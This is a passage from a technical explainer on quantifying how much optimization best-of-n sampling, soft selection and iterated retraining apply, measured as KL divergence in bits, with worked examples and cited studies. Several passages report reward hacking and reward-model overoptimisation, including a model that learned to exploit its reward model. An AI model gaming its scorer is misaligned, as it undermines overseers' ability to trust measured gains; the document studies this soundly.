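Further sampling can still be harmful after the divergence levels off. Another of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100 the divergence is 2.03 bits, close to the 2 bits needed to pick the best of the four common outputs. Around n = 10,000 the rare output starts to appear, and the divergence climbs towards 13.3 bits. If the scorer overrates the rare output, an engineer who saw the curve flatten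 at n = 100 would have had no warning of the problem.

### Estimating the divergence from the winners

With a real model, nobody can list every output and its stretch. But multiplying the token probabilities of any text the model has written gives that text's base probability. Beirami and colleagues build an estimator from a single number, ε, the base probability of the winner of a best-of-n run.

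The estimator treats the winner as if it were the best output the model could write. The winner then occupies the last stretch of the line, from 1 − ε to 1, and wins with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. That stretch contributes

[1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε)

Everything below the winner counts as free of ties, so the rising curve n·uⁿ⁻¹ applies from 0 up to 1 − ε. Integrating its contribution gives

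(1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n]

The estimate is the sum of the two terms, in nats. Converted to bits, the estimate for twenty candidates is 1.00 when the winner has a base probability of 0.5, 2.65 when it is 0.125, and 2.92 when it is 0.05. At a probability of one in a million, it is 2.95 bits, the same as the formula gives.

The estimate provably lies between zero and the formula's value. The same expression is also provably an upper bound on the true divergence if ε is the probability of the best possible output. In practice the winner may not be the best possible output, in which case the engineer has the wrong ε and the bound isn't guaranteed. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate, averaged over many runs, is still an upper bound. They found no counterexample in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have no proof. A report that uses the estimator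 should therefore call the result an estimate, not a bound. It should also average over many runs, because a rare high-scoring output that appears in only some runs can make single estimates vary widely.

Beirami and colleagues compared the formula and the estimator on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using four prompts from the Alpaca instruction collection. Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", leave the model little choice of answer. For these, the formula was already loose at about twenty samples, while the estimator stayed close to the proved upper bound. They calculated that bound using the best output's probability, which they estimated from 100 samples. The scorer was the model's own log-probability, which ranks the most likely text highest and so produces about the largest error possible. A second scorer that preferred short answers showed similar trends.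 They describe the prompts as cherry-picked, so the experiment shows that large errors occur with real models but doesn't measure how common they are.

Like the formula, the estimator assumes that no two outputs share a score. Under the pass/fail test with n = 64, entering the winning program's own tiny probability gives the same 4.58 bits as the formula, but the true figure is 3.00 bits. The engineer should enter the pass rate instead.

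Since the error depends on the prompt, she also needs to average over prompts. Suppose half of her prompts have a single best answer with a probability of 0.5, and the other half call for long programs without ties. The divergence for best-of-64 is then 1 bit on the first half and 4.58 bits on the second, for an average of 2.79 bits. Applying the formula once to the whole set would give 4.58 bits.

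### Full texts and final answers

In many tasks, a model writes a long piece of reasoning and then a short answer. It might solve a mathematics problem one time in eight and never write the same solution twice. Someone who picks the best of 64 solutions can measure KL divergence on the full texts or only on the final answers, and the results depend on what the scorer evaluates.

| What the scorer rewards | KL on full texts (bits) | KL on right or wrong answers (bits) |
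| --- | --- | --- |
| A right answer and nothing else | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A right answer first, then style | 4.58 | 3.00 |
| Style alone, unrelated to correctness | 4.58 | 0 |

The chain rule for KL divergence explains all three rows. The divergence on texts equals the divergence on answers plus the average divergence among texts that share an answer. The second part, which here measures selection for style, is zero in the first row because the choice among right solutions is random. It is 1.58 bits in the second row and the full 4.58 bits in the third. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the chain rule as in the first row to show that, when a selected distribution depends on outputs only through their scores, the divergence between the score distributions equals the divergence between the output distributions.

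The difference is greatest when the model is already good. If it gets the problem right 90% of the time, selecting for correctness can add at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, measured over right and wrong answers. A tie-free ranking of the texts still gives 4.58 bits, nearly all of which reflects selection on wording.

The text-level figure suits claims about how far the outputs have moved from the base model. It is comparable to the KL divergence of a model trained by reinforcement learning, which researchers normally compute from token probabilities, and it is the relevant figure if somebody will read the texts or train on them. Claims about decisions or correctness call for the answer-level figure. Reporting that "selection applied 4.58 bits" would mislead readers about a maths system whose answers moved by 0.15 bits.

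The pool method described earlier for estimating true value also gives the answer-level divergence, if the engineer adds up the weights of the samples that share an answer. With five samples and n = 2, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, from worst score to best. If the first and fourth samples answer A and the others answer B, the base shares are 40% and 60%, and the winners' shares are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.03 bits for the answers, compared with 0.28 for the texts. The method works only if most answers occur many times in the pool.

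### Win rates and drawing until a threshold

Without ties, the winner beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1). With ties, this is also only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win. For the coin, the win rate approaches 75% as n grows, because the winner is almost always heads and ties with a fresh draw half the time. With a pass rate of 1/8, the limit is 93.75%, or 1 minus half the pass rate. The win rate falls below n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2, where δ is again the largest probability of a single output or tied group.

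The errors in the two formulas affect published comparisons differently. Several papers compare best-of-n with other methods by plotting measured win rates or scores against KL divergence, using the formula to calculate the divergence for best-of-n. Where ties were common, the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the base model, so the plots placed it too far to the right and the comparison was unfair to it.

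An engineer who draws until a program reaches a threshold may not know the pass rate p, and so cannot calculate the divergence log(1/p) directly. Beirami and colleagues show that she can estimate it from the number of draws M in each run, using the harmonic number

H₍M−1₎ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) nats

with zero for a run that succeeds on the first draw. The average of this quantity is exactly log(1/p). A run that ends on the fifth draw contributes 3.01 bits, and one that ends on the 150th contributes 8.06. The more obvious choice, log M, comes out about 0.83 bits too low on average when p is small. For small p the estimate varies from run to run about as much as rank bits do, so she should again average over 100 runs or so. The estimate is too low if she abandons long searches, since the runs with the largest M are then missing.

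Beirami and colleagues find that, at equal divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate but the threshold rule gets more reward from a given number of samples. At 4.58 bits and without ties, best-of-64 beats a fresh draw 98.5% of the time, and the threshold rule does so 97.9% of the time with an average of 24 draws. For most purposes, using 40 fewer draws on average seems worth losing 0.6 percentage points.

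### Soft selection

Always taking the top-ranked candidate makes a selector vulnerable to the scorer's mistakes. Soft best-of-n draws the winner from the n candidates by weighted chance instead, with weights proportional to

exp(β × score)

At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the result is an ordinary base sample. As β grows, soft best-of-n approaches best-of-n. (Some papers use a parameter that works in the opposite direction, like a temperature.) Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested soft best-of-n with a small language model, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a stronger model as the judge of harmlessness. When the scorer was weak, best-of-n did worse at large n, and a moderate β reduced the damage.

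For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

log[n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−β))] nats

The bound is correctly zero at β = 0. For large β it tends to log n, the selection budget, which exceeds the best-of-n formula by (n−1)/n nats. According to the paper's appendix, the gap between the bound and the true divergence vanishes as β grows, but that cannot be right because the true divergence never exceeds the best-of-n formula. The paper leaves a tighter bound to future work.

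An upper bound follows from a technique in the same appendix. Drawing a winner with these weights is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, divided by β, to each score and taking the highest total. If each candidate and its noise count as a single output, soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n on these combined outputs. Combined outputs never tie, so their divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Discarding the noise afterwards cannot increase the divergence, so the best-of-n formula is an upper bound for soft selection at every β. The same argument holds for any scorer with independent random errors, including the broken scorer that returns random numbers.

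A third bound comes from letting n grow with β fixed. The winner's distribution then approaches the tilted distribution, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by exp(β × score) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n with finitely many candidates is never further from the base than the tilted distribution is. With β = 5 and scores that are quantiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, the tilted distribution is 0.94 bits from the base.

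| Upper bound at β = 5 (bits) | n = 20 | n = 64 | n = 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aminian and colleagues | 4.15 | 5.49 | 7.02 |
| Best-of-n formula | 2.95 | 4.58 | 8.52 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

An engineer who ran soft selection over a thousand candidates at β = 5 and reported 8.52 bits would overstate the optimization power by a factor of nine. With quantile scores and a large β, the tilted distribution is about log β − 1 nats from the base, so β plays the role that n plays in best-of-n. At β = 64 the limit is 4.56 bits, almost the same as for best-of-64.

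Real scores are seldom quantiles, and the tilted distribution is then hard to calculate. Phan and colleagues give an estimator that uses only the selection weights, subtracting their entropy from log n. For example, four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, at β = 4, have weights of 0.04, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.64. The entropy of these weights is 1.43 bits, so the estimate for this pool is 2 − 1.43 = 0.57 bits. Averaged over many pools, the estimator is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is never looser than Aminian and colleagues' bound, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than 1 bit. A computer search suggests that the worst excess is nearer 0.2 bits. The estimator also tends to log n at very large β, so it is sensible to report the smaller of the averaged estimate and the value from the best-of-n formula.

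### A random number of candidates, and selection in blocks

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a variant with a random n. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Without ties, the probability at quantile u changes by a factor of (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), and they derive the exact divergence:

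D = log(μ+1) − 1 + exp(−μ−1)·[Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1)]/μ nats

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in mathematical software. With an average of four candidates this gives 0.71 bits, and with an average of twenty it gives 2.88. Putting those averages into the best-of-n formula gives 0.92 and 2.95, so the shortcut is poor for small n and tolerable for larger n.

Best-of-Poisson gets almost the highest average score possible for its divergence. For evenly spread scores, Khalaf and colleagues find that it uses at most 0.007 nats more than the minimum any method would need for the same average score. A fixed n is also close to the minimum, with best-of-4 using about 0.03 bits more and best-of-20 less than 0.002 bits more. Switching to best-of-Poisson therefore saves few bits, and its formula is useful mainly for correctly reporting systems that already use it.

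A much larger correction applies when selection happens several times within one output. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next block, a scorer that can judge unfinished work picks one, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the average number of blocks times the best-of-n formula. Choosing among four versions of every 50-token block in a 500-token program takes ten selections and gives at most 9.18 bits. Writing four complete programs and keeping the best also generates 2,000 tokens in total, but gives at most 0.92 bits.

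## Adding rounds when the model is retrained on the winners

The engineer can also repeat selection by retraining the model between rounds. She draws programs in batches of four, keeps the best of each batch, and trains the model on these winners until its ordinary output resembles them. Then she draws new batches from the retrained model and repeats the process. If training copies the winners' distribution perfectly, each new round starts from that distribution.

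The quantile argument for a single choice also applies to this loop, with every program measured by its quantile in the original base distribution. After one round, a draw from the retrained model has a quantile of at most t with probability t⁴. Four draws all fall at or below t with probability (t⁴)⁴ = t¹⁶, so the second round's winners follow the best-of-16 distribution of the original model. Each further round multiplies the exponent by four. T perfect rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single best-of-n^T, so five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

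*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, stated this result informally. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) used it to work out what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. The result requires the same ranking in every round, but the batch size can change, so rounds of 4, 8 and 2 are equivalent to best-of-64.

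| | One round of four (bits) | Sum over five rounds (bits) | True total from the fixed base (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection budget | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 4.59 | 8.56 |
| Expected rank bits | 3.01 | 15.03 | 10.83 |

Only the budgets add. For the other two measures, the engineer should multiply the batch sizes first and apply the formula once, to 1,024.

The sum of the rank bits is too high mainly because even an unselected draw averages 1.44 rank bits, and the sum includes that amount once for every round. Including it only once gives 9.26 bits, which is too low.

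### Why the KL figures do not add

Call the base distribution p₀ and the distributions after one and two rounds p₁ and p₂. The log of p₂/p₀ is the log of p₂/p₁ plus the log of p₁/p₀. Averaging over the second round's winners gives

D(p₂‖p₀) = D(p₂‖p₁) + average over p₂ of log(p₁/p₀)

The last term resembles the first round's divergence, except that the divergence is an average over p₁. The second round favours the same programs as the first, so its winners are programs that the first round had already made much more likely.

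At quantile u, the first round's log factor is log 4 + 3 log u, and the average of log u over best-of-m winners is −1/m. Over its own winners, the first round therefore scores log 4 − 3/4 nats, or 0.92 bits. Over the second round's winners it scores log 4 − 3/16 nats, or 1.73 bits. Adding the second round's own 0.92 gives 2.65 bits, the figure for best-of-16. The same calculation for all five rounds gives:

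| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bits, averaged over that round's winners | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4.59 |
| Bits, averaged over the final winners | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 0.92 | 8.56 |

By the end, each early round counts for almost its full budget of 2 bits. The best-of-n formula subtracts nearly 1 nat once for the whole run, while the naive sum subtracts three quarters of a nat five times.

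The naive sum of the per-round figures isn't a lower bound either. Suppose the engineer selects for speed in the first round and for a comment style unrelated to speed in the second. The two divergences add exactly, to 1.84 bits. If she instead selects the fastest of four in the first round and the slowest of four in the second, the total divergence from the base is only 0.66 bits, because the second round undoes much of the first. When the scorer changes between rounds, the total can fall anywhere in this range or outside it, so the sum is a poor guide to the distance from the base.

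Soft selection shows a similar gap. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) modelled people picking one of K generated images, with better images more likely to win, and a generator retrained on the picks. When K is large, each round tilts the distribution with β = 1. The β values add, so t rounds give the tilted distribution with β = t. With quantile scores, five rounds at β = 1 end 0.94 bits from the base, but the five per-round divergences sum to 0.22 bits.

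When Gao and colleagues extended their scaling law to repeated rounds of reinforcement learning in 2022, they assumed instead that the square root of the KL divergence adds across rounds, because KL seemed to grow that way in their training runs. This is roughly right for small soft steps, where the divergence grows with the square of β. For five rounds of best-of-4, it gives 25 times the first round's 0.92 bits, or 22.9 bits, far above the true figure of 8.56.

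### What training stores, and what it costs

Suppose the engineer draws five batches of four from the unmodified model and keeps the best of the five batch winners. Nothing passes from one batch to the next, so this is best-of-20, with a divergence of 2.95 bits. She makes five choices among four, but she discards four of the batch winners, and the choices that produced them don't count toward the budget for the program she keeps. That program was chosen once from four and once from five, which gives a budget of 2 + 2.32 = 4.32 bits.

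In the retraining loop, she draws the fifth round's candidates from a model that already writes like the best of 256 draws from the original model. Picking the best of four then applies as much selection as picking the best of 1,024 from the original. The retrained model's weights store the earlier selection, so every later draw benefits from it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as amortizing the search.

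Storing it takes many winners per round, because one example isn't enough to train a model to match a distribution. With 1,000 winners in each of four retrainings, the engineer draws 16,000 programs before the final batch, and the training takes additional compute. If she needs only one program, drawing 1,024 from the unmodified model takes far less compute. Each additional program takes four draws with the loop and 1,024 without it, so the loop uses fewer draws in total if she needs at least 16 programs. That threshold can be lower if training on one task also improves the model on others.

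The model also has to generalize from its training set. If it only memorized the first round's M winners, later rounds could never produce anything outside the first 4M candidates, so the whole loop could select no more strongly than a single choice among those 4M. With M = 100, that is at most 8.64 bits, less than the nominal 10 bits for five rounds. There is also a 68% chance that none of those 400 candidates is in the top 1/1,024 of programs.

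Statisticians have run loops of this kind since Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method of 1999, which fits a simple distribution to the best samples, draws from it and refits. *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability* (Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which a loop can reach a target with polynomially many samples when direct sampling would need exponentially many. A model fitted to m samples may be quite inaccurate, but it must not underrepresent any part of the target by more than a factor polynomial in m, apart from an exponentially small remainder. The paper's algorithm also corrects each round's samples, accepting or rejecting them by relative likelihood, so that fitting errors do not build up. The proofs do not yet cover language models, and the experiments with GPT-2 on scheduling and spanning trees are only illustrative.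 Still, the condition implies that the danger in retraining is losing the rare good outputs that later rounds would have selected.

### Ties and finite outputs

The n^T result still holds when there are ties. If an output occupies the interval from a to b on the line, best-of-n moves the interval's ends to aⁿ and bⁿ, and a second round moves them to a^(n²) and b^(n²). However, the KL divergence no longer follows the formula with ties.

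One base program in eight passes the pass/fail test. After T rounds of best-of-four selection, the share of failures is 7/8 raised to the power 4^T, which is 58.6% after one round, 11.8% after two and 0.02% after three. The divergence from the base is 0.38 bits after one round, 2.14 after two and 3.00 after three. Rounds four and five each add 2 bits to the selection budget, but the divergence stays at 3.00 bits because almost every program already passes.

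Yang and colleagues prove the general version for a finite set of outputs. If the loop never mixes the base model back in, it converges to only the highest-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. The divergence from the base model therefore converges to log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the total probability the base model gave those outputs. Ferbach and colleagues find the same limit for soft selection, and *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to people whose preferences vary randomly.

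The *Faster WIND* proof uses a formula for an output's best-of-n probability that is correct only if no output is drawn more than once. The formula multiplies n by the output's base probability and by a power of the share of outputs that score no higher. For a fair coin where heads scores higher and n = 4, it gives heads a probability of 2. Sessa and colleagues include a correction for repeats, which gives the bⁿ − aⁿ expression used earlier. The limit that *Faster WIND* derives is still correct, and the error is negligible for long texts.

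### Imperfect copies

Real training falls short of the winners' distribution in one way and overshoots it in another. To illustrate the shortfall, suppose each retrained model writes like the winners half the time and like its predecessor the other half. Each round then makes the best programs 2.5 times as likely, compared with four times for a perfect copy. After five rounds they are 98 times as likely as under the base model, which is 6.6 bits, compared with 10 bits for best-of-1,024.

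The overshoot comes from lost variety. If each retraining drops half of the equally good ways to write a program, regardless of score, that loss adds 1 bit of KL divergence per round without improving quality. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the base would be 13.56 bits, of which selection by the scorer accounts for 8.56.

An engineer with access to the original and final models can measure the total without assuming that the retrained model copied the winners accurately. She samples texts from the final model, takes the log of the ratio of each text's probability under the final model to its probability under the original, and averages the results. This average measures the model's total change, including the loss of variety, and doesn't separate out the part due to selection.

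How much variety survives depends partly on the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning on winners minimizes the divergence averaged over the winners' distribution, which tends to keep all the good outputs but may let in some bad ones. Averaging the divergence over the new model's outputs instead avoids bad outputs but may drop good ones. *Search-E1* (2026) compared the two objectives over three cycles of self-training on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search engine. The first objective, with clipping, kept more variety (an entropy of 0.69, versus 0.41 for the second) and had a slightly higher average score (0.440 versus 0.428).

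Variety can fall over many rounds even when each step looks harmless. In experiments on repeated self-distillation with a small Qwen model, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) found that entropy could rise or fall in a single step but drifted downward over the run. Sampling error also accumulates. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses retraining on purely synthetic data and shows that collapse is unavoidable if every round uses the same number of samples. According to its bound, the error stays below twice its initial value if the number of samples doubles each round, although this also doubles the compute needed for sampling each time.

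To measure how much of a change comes from selection, the engineer can do a neutral run, which repeats the same loop but picks the winners at random instead of by score. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes close to this. It gave models a trait, such as talking about bliss, and retrained them over many cycles on their own unselected documents. With enough data, the trait persisted without growing. Some runs with little data amplified a trait, but in one of them, raising the number of seed documents from 24 to 26 made the trait decay instead. Retraining alone thus did not reliably move traits in any direction, which supports attributing a steady rise in score to selection by the scorer.

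Sessa and colleagues repeated a small n because the best n isn't known in advance, sampling from best-of-n takes a lot of compute when n is large, and raising a text's estimated quantile to the power n − 1 magnifies errors in the estimate. They trained a T5 model to summarize news articles by imitating the best of 2 or 4 samples from an "anchor" model, which they replaced with the current model every 1,000 steps. Rewards kept rising, while those of models trained to imitate a fixed best-of-4, 8 or 16 levelled off, the smallest n first. At a given KL divergence from the base, both methods reached about the same reward quantile, as the n^T result predicts.

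The practical version, J-BOND, imitates best-of-2 and moves the anchor a little at every step. On Google's Gemma 7B, its KL divergence from the starting model rose linearly, as it does in an ideal loop of best-of-2, which gains 1 bit per round after the first few rounds. Moving the anchor only every 50 steps gave the same rewards at a clearly higher divergence. Part of that version's divergence therefore added no reward, and measuring KL alone would have made it look more optimized than J-BOND.

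### Mixing the base model back in

Many loops pull each new model back towards the original. Yang and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies powers of the distributions, much as a KL penalty does. Suppose the new model is proportional to the winners' distribution to the power α times the base to the power 1 − α. Without ties, a model equivalent to best-of-m becomes one equivalent to best-of-m′, where

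m′ = 1 + α(nm − 1)

For n = 4 and α = 0.2, m goes from 1 to 1.6, then 2.08, and approaches 4, so no number of rounds gets past best-of-4, or 0.92 bits. With α = 0.24 the limit is best-of-19, or 2.88 bits. When α reaches 1/n, here 0.25, there is no finite limit. At α = 0.5, five rounds reach the equivalent of best-of-47.5, and m then roughly doubles every round. Yang and colleagues prove that the loop always converges, but they assume a finite set of outputs. For long texts, the loop may not converge until the probability is concentrated on very few outputs, so a weak pull towards the base offers less protection than the theorem might suggest.

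Ferbach and colleagues instead mix the training data. For every sample from the base there are λ winners, each chosen from K candidates. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), they prove that the divergence from the base never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)) nats

The condition means that winners make up less than 1/K of the training data. The bound holds because choosing one of K outputs makes no output more than K times likelier. If no output is more than r times likelier than under the base, then after the next round none is more than (1 + λKr)/(1 + λ) times likelier. Over repeated rounds, this limit converges to 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)).

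With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, one training text in six is a winner and the bound is 1.32 bits. This is very loose as a bound on KL because it treats every output as if its probability had risen by the maximum. For best-of-4 without ties, the actual limit of the KL is 0.05 bits, so this much base data stops nearly all the accumulation. If winners make up half of the data, the condition fails, and about 46% of the model's output eventually collapses onto the very top of the ranking while the rest stays spread out.

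Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the chooser preferred images that a classifier rated as likely airplanes, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. When it preferred images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class, the class proportions still became uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Adding two real images for every winner kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. If each choice was among 20 images, the theorem would require λ below 1/19, so the loop stayed stable well outside the range the proof covers.

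Besides base data, another remedy is to select with several different reward functions. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that this can, under certain conditions, lead to a stable distribution that covers several high-scoring regions. The n^T result does not describe such a loop, because the loop has no single ranking.

### What repeated rounds have gained in practice

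The ideal loop adds nearly the same number of bits every round. Measured gains usually shrink, and sometimes reverse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model, training a new reward model each round and using a much larger one to stand in for human judgement. Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods. Models that started from the previous round's model also inherited its KL divergence, and one that had learned to exploit its reward model was hard to repair. In the simplest version of starting from the previous model, the average true score never got above zero in rounds three and four. The most robust method was to restart from the base model each round and train the reward model on all the preference data so far. Earlier rounds then influence the new model through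 the reward model, and its KL divergence starts again from zero.

The distances in that study are far beyond what sampling could reach. In the first round, true scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Reaching that distance would take around 10⁸⁷ samples with best-of-n, or 145 rounds of a perfect best-of-4 loop.

Some of the KL divergence that such training adds can be removed afterwards. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 67.9 to 73.8, at a divergence of 0.041. A fresh copy of the base model, trained to imitate the result, scored 71.1 at a divergence of 0.010, keeping over half of the gain at a quarter of the divergence. An earlier checkpoint of the first model scored lower, 70.6, at a larger divergence of 0.022. After three such batches, the imitating model scored 76.4.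 These divergences are so small that they are probably per-token averages, which would have to be multiplied by the length of the answers before comparing them with the best-of-n formula.

Yang and colleagues tested three rounds of several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, their own method rose from 7.99 to 8.20, while their variant of J-BOND fell from 7.86 to 7.78. The selection budget grew each round in both cases, but neither the budget nor the KL divergence measures progress on a test that was not used for selection, such as MT-Bench. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in self-play, where a model trains on problems it has generated. The average mathematics score of one such method, R-Zero, fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version that penalized repetition kept improving and reached 52.6.

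The clearest sustained gains come from loops that check answers by running them. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) had models write programs for ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, with 6,000 attempts per puzzle in each round. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an extra 27% of the training puzzles, though the gains slowed in later rounds. Without retraining, the model's search levelled off after about 5,200 attempts. One round of retraining raised the level it reached, even with the same amount of compute.

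Retraining on a mixture of the best and worst programs worked better than retraining on correct programs alone. Each program in the mixture was relabelled as a correct answer to whatever puzzle it did solve. With 3,000 samples per puzzle, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of puzzles before retraining, 34.7% after training on correct programs alone, and 36.5% after training on the mixture. The programs still grew more alike from round to round on puzzles the system had solved, but on unsolved puzzles their variety held steady after an initial drop.

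We can't use the n^T rule to measure these gains in bits, because the losers also supplied training data and half of the attempts in each round were edits of earlier programs.

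## Adding rounds when each candidate is a changed copy of a parent

In the engineer's original plan for five rounds of four candidates, the model edits each round's winning program. Nobody retrains the model, so only the program changes.

The n^T result doesn't cover this loop, because it holds only if every new candidate is a fresh draw from the winners' distribution. An edited winner can score well above or below that distribution. A series of edits can also produce a program that the model would almost never write in one attempt, even without selection.

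### Why a fixed base misleads

Suppose the starting program scores 0 and each edit changes the score by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of four such changes averages +1.03, with a variance of 0.49. After five rounds, the score of the engineer's program averages 5.15, with a variance of 2.46.

If she had instead made all twenty candidates by separately editing the starting program, the best would have averaged +1.87. Even the best of 1,024 single edits would average only about +3.25. The lineage gets further because its changes add up. Even without selection, the score after five successive edits has a standard deviation of 2.24.

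The obvious base distribution is one unselected edit of the starting program, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For two normal distributions whose means differ by d, with variance s² after selection and s₀² in the reference, the KL divergence is

D = ½ · [(s² + d²)/s₀² − 1 − ln(s²/s₀²)] nats

The distribution of the engineer's final program is close enough to normal for the formula to work well. With s² = 2.46, d = 5.15 and s₀² = 1, it gives 13.5 nats, or 19.5 bits. But she chose one of four programs five times, which is a selection budget of only 10 bits, so selection cannot account for all 19.5. Much of the total comes from comparing a program edited five times with programs edited once.

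Five unselected edits have mean 0 and variance 5, so by the same formula they are 1.7 bits from the fixed base even without any selection. Comparing the engineer's program with those five unselected edits, so that s₀² = 5, gives 2.75 nats, or 4.0 bits.

| Rounds | Mean score with selection | No selection, from fixed base (bits) | Selection, from fixed base (bits) | Selection, from unselected edits (bits) |
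| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 1.7 | 19.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.29 | 4.8 | 78.1 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 20.59 | 11.5 | 310 | 15.4 |

The last column grows linearly with the number of rounds, T, and the column before it grows quadratically. When the means are far apart, the divergence is about half the squared distance between them, measured in standard deviations of the reference. The mean rises in proportion to T. The fixed base always has a standard deviation of 1, so the squared distance from it grows as T². The standard deviation of T unselected edits grows as √T, so the squared distance in those units grows only as T.

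Measuring from a fixed base also counts the model's own tendencies as selection. Five rounds of selection end 37.3 bits from the fixed base if the model's edits raise the score by 0.5 on average, but only 7.5 bits from it if they lower the score by 0.5 on average. The amount of selection is the same in both cases, and the divergence from five unselected edits is 4.0 bits in both.

### The neutral run and its bound

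The right reference for a lineage is therefore a neutral run, in which the model still makes four edits per round but the engineer keeps one at random. When the edits are independent, a random one of four has the same distribution as a single edit, so she can have the model make only one edit per round and keep it. A neutral run of five rounds then takes five edits, compared with twenty for the selected run.

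We can bound how far selection moves the final program from the neutral run's final program by first considering one round. From a given parent, the neutral run draws one program from the model's edits of that parent, and the selected run takes the best of n draws from the same edits. This is ordinary best-of-n, so the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats for any parent.

Now treat the whole sequence of kept programs, from the first round to the last, as a single outcome, and call it the path. The chain rule for KL divergence says that the divergence between selected and neutral paths is the sum of the rounds' divergences, each averaged over the parents that the selected run actually reaches. None of these averages can exceed the best-of-n formula, so

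D(selected path ‖ neutral path) ≤ T · [log n − (n−1)/n] nats

The chain rule also splits the same quantity another way:

D(path) = D(final program) + average divergence between paths that end in the same program

The last term cannot be negative, so the bound also applies to the final program. This is a simple case of the argument that Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) made for whole populations in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. For five rounds of four candidates, the bound is 5 × 0.918 = 4.59 bits, and the normal example comes to 4.0 bits.

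Five rounds of retraining on winners reached 8.56 bits, well above 4.59. The bound doesn't apply there because each round of retraining involves a separate choice for every text in the training set, rather than the single choice per round in a lineage, and the retrained model combines thousands of these choices.

The n-times cap also applies to the step taken in each round, so T rounds make any path, and any final program, at most n^T times as likely as in the neutral run. If one neutral run in a million ends with a program that deletes the transaction log, then after five rounds of four candidates, at most about one selected run in a thousand does. The engineer has to measure the neutral rate after five edits, because repeated editing may itself make such programs more common.

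Many loops also include the parent among the candidates, so that the score never falls. Each round then chooses among n + 1 candidates, and the neutral run must keep the parent with probability 1/(n+1). The best-of-n formula no longer bounds each round, because the parent isn't a random draw. If a round has four edits and they are always worse than the parent, the scorer keeps the parent every time, while a random choice keeps it one time in five. The divergence is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but the formula for five candidates gives 1.17. The selection budget, log₂(n+1) bits per round, is still a valid bound.

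### Selection that shapes only the path

In the normal example, the paths differ by exactly 4.59 bits and the final programs by about 3.97. The other 0.62 bits come from selection making the rise steadier, which the final score alone doesn't show. Neutral runs that reach +5.15 by luck tend to do so in uneven steps, with one or two large jumps, while selection produces a similar gain in every round.

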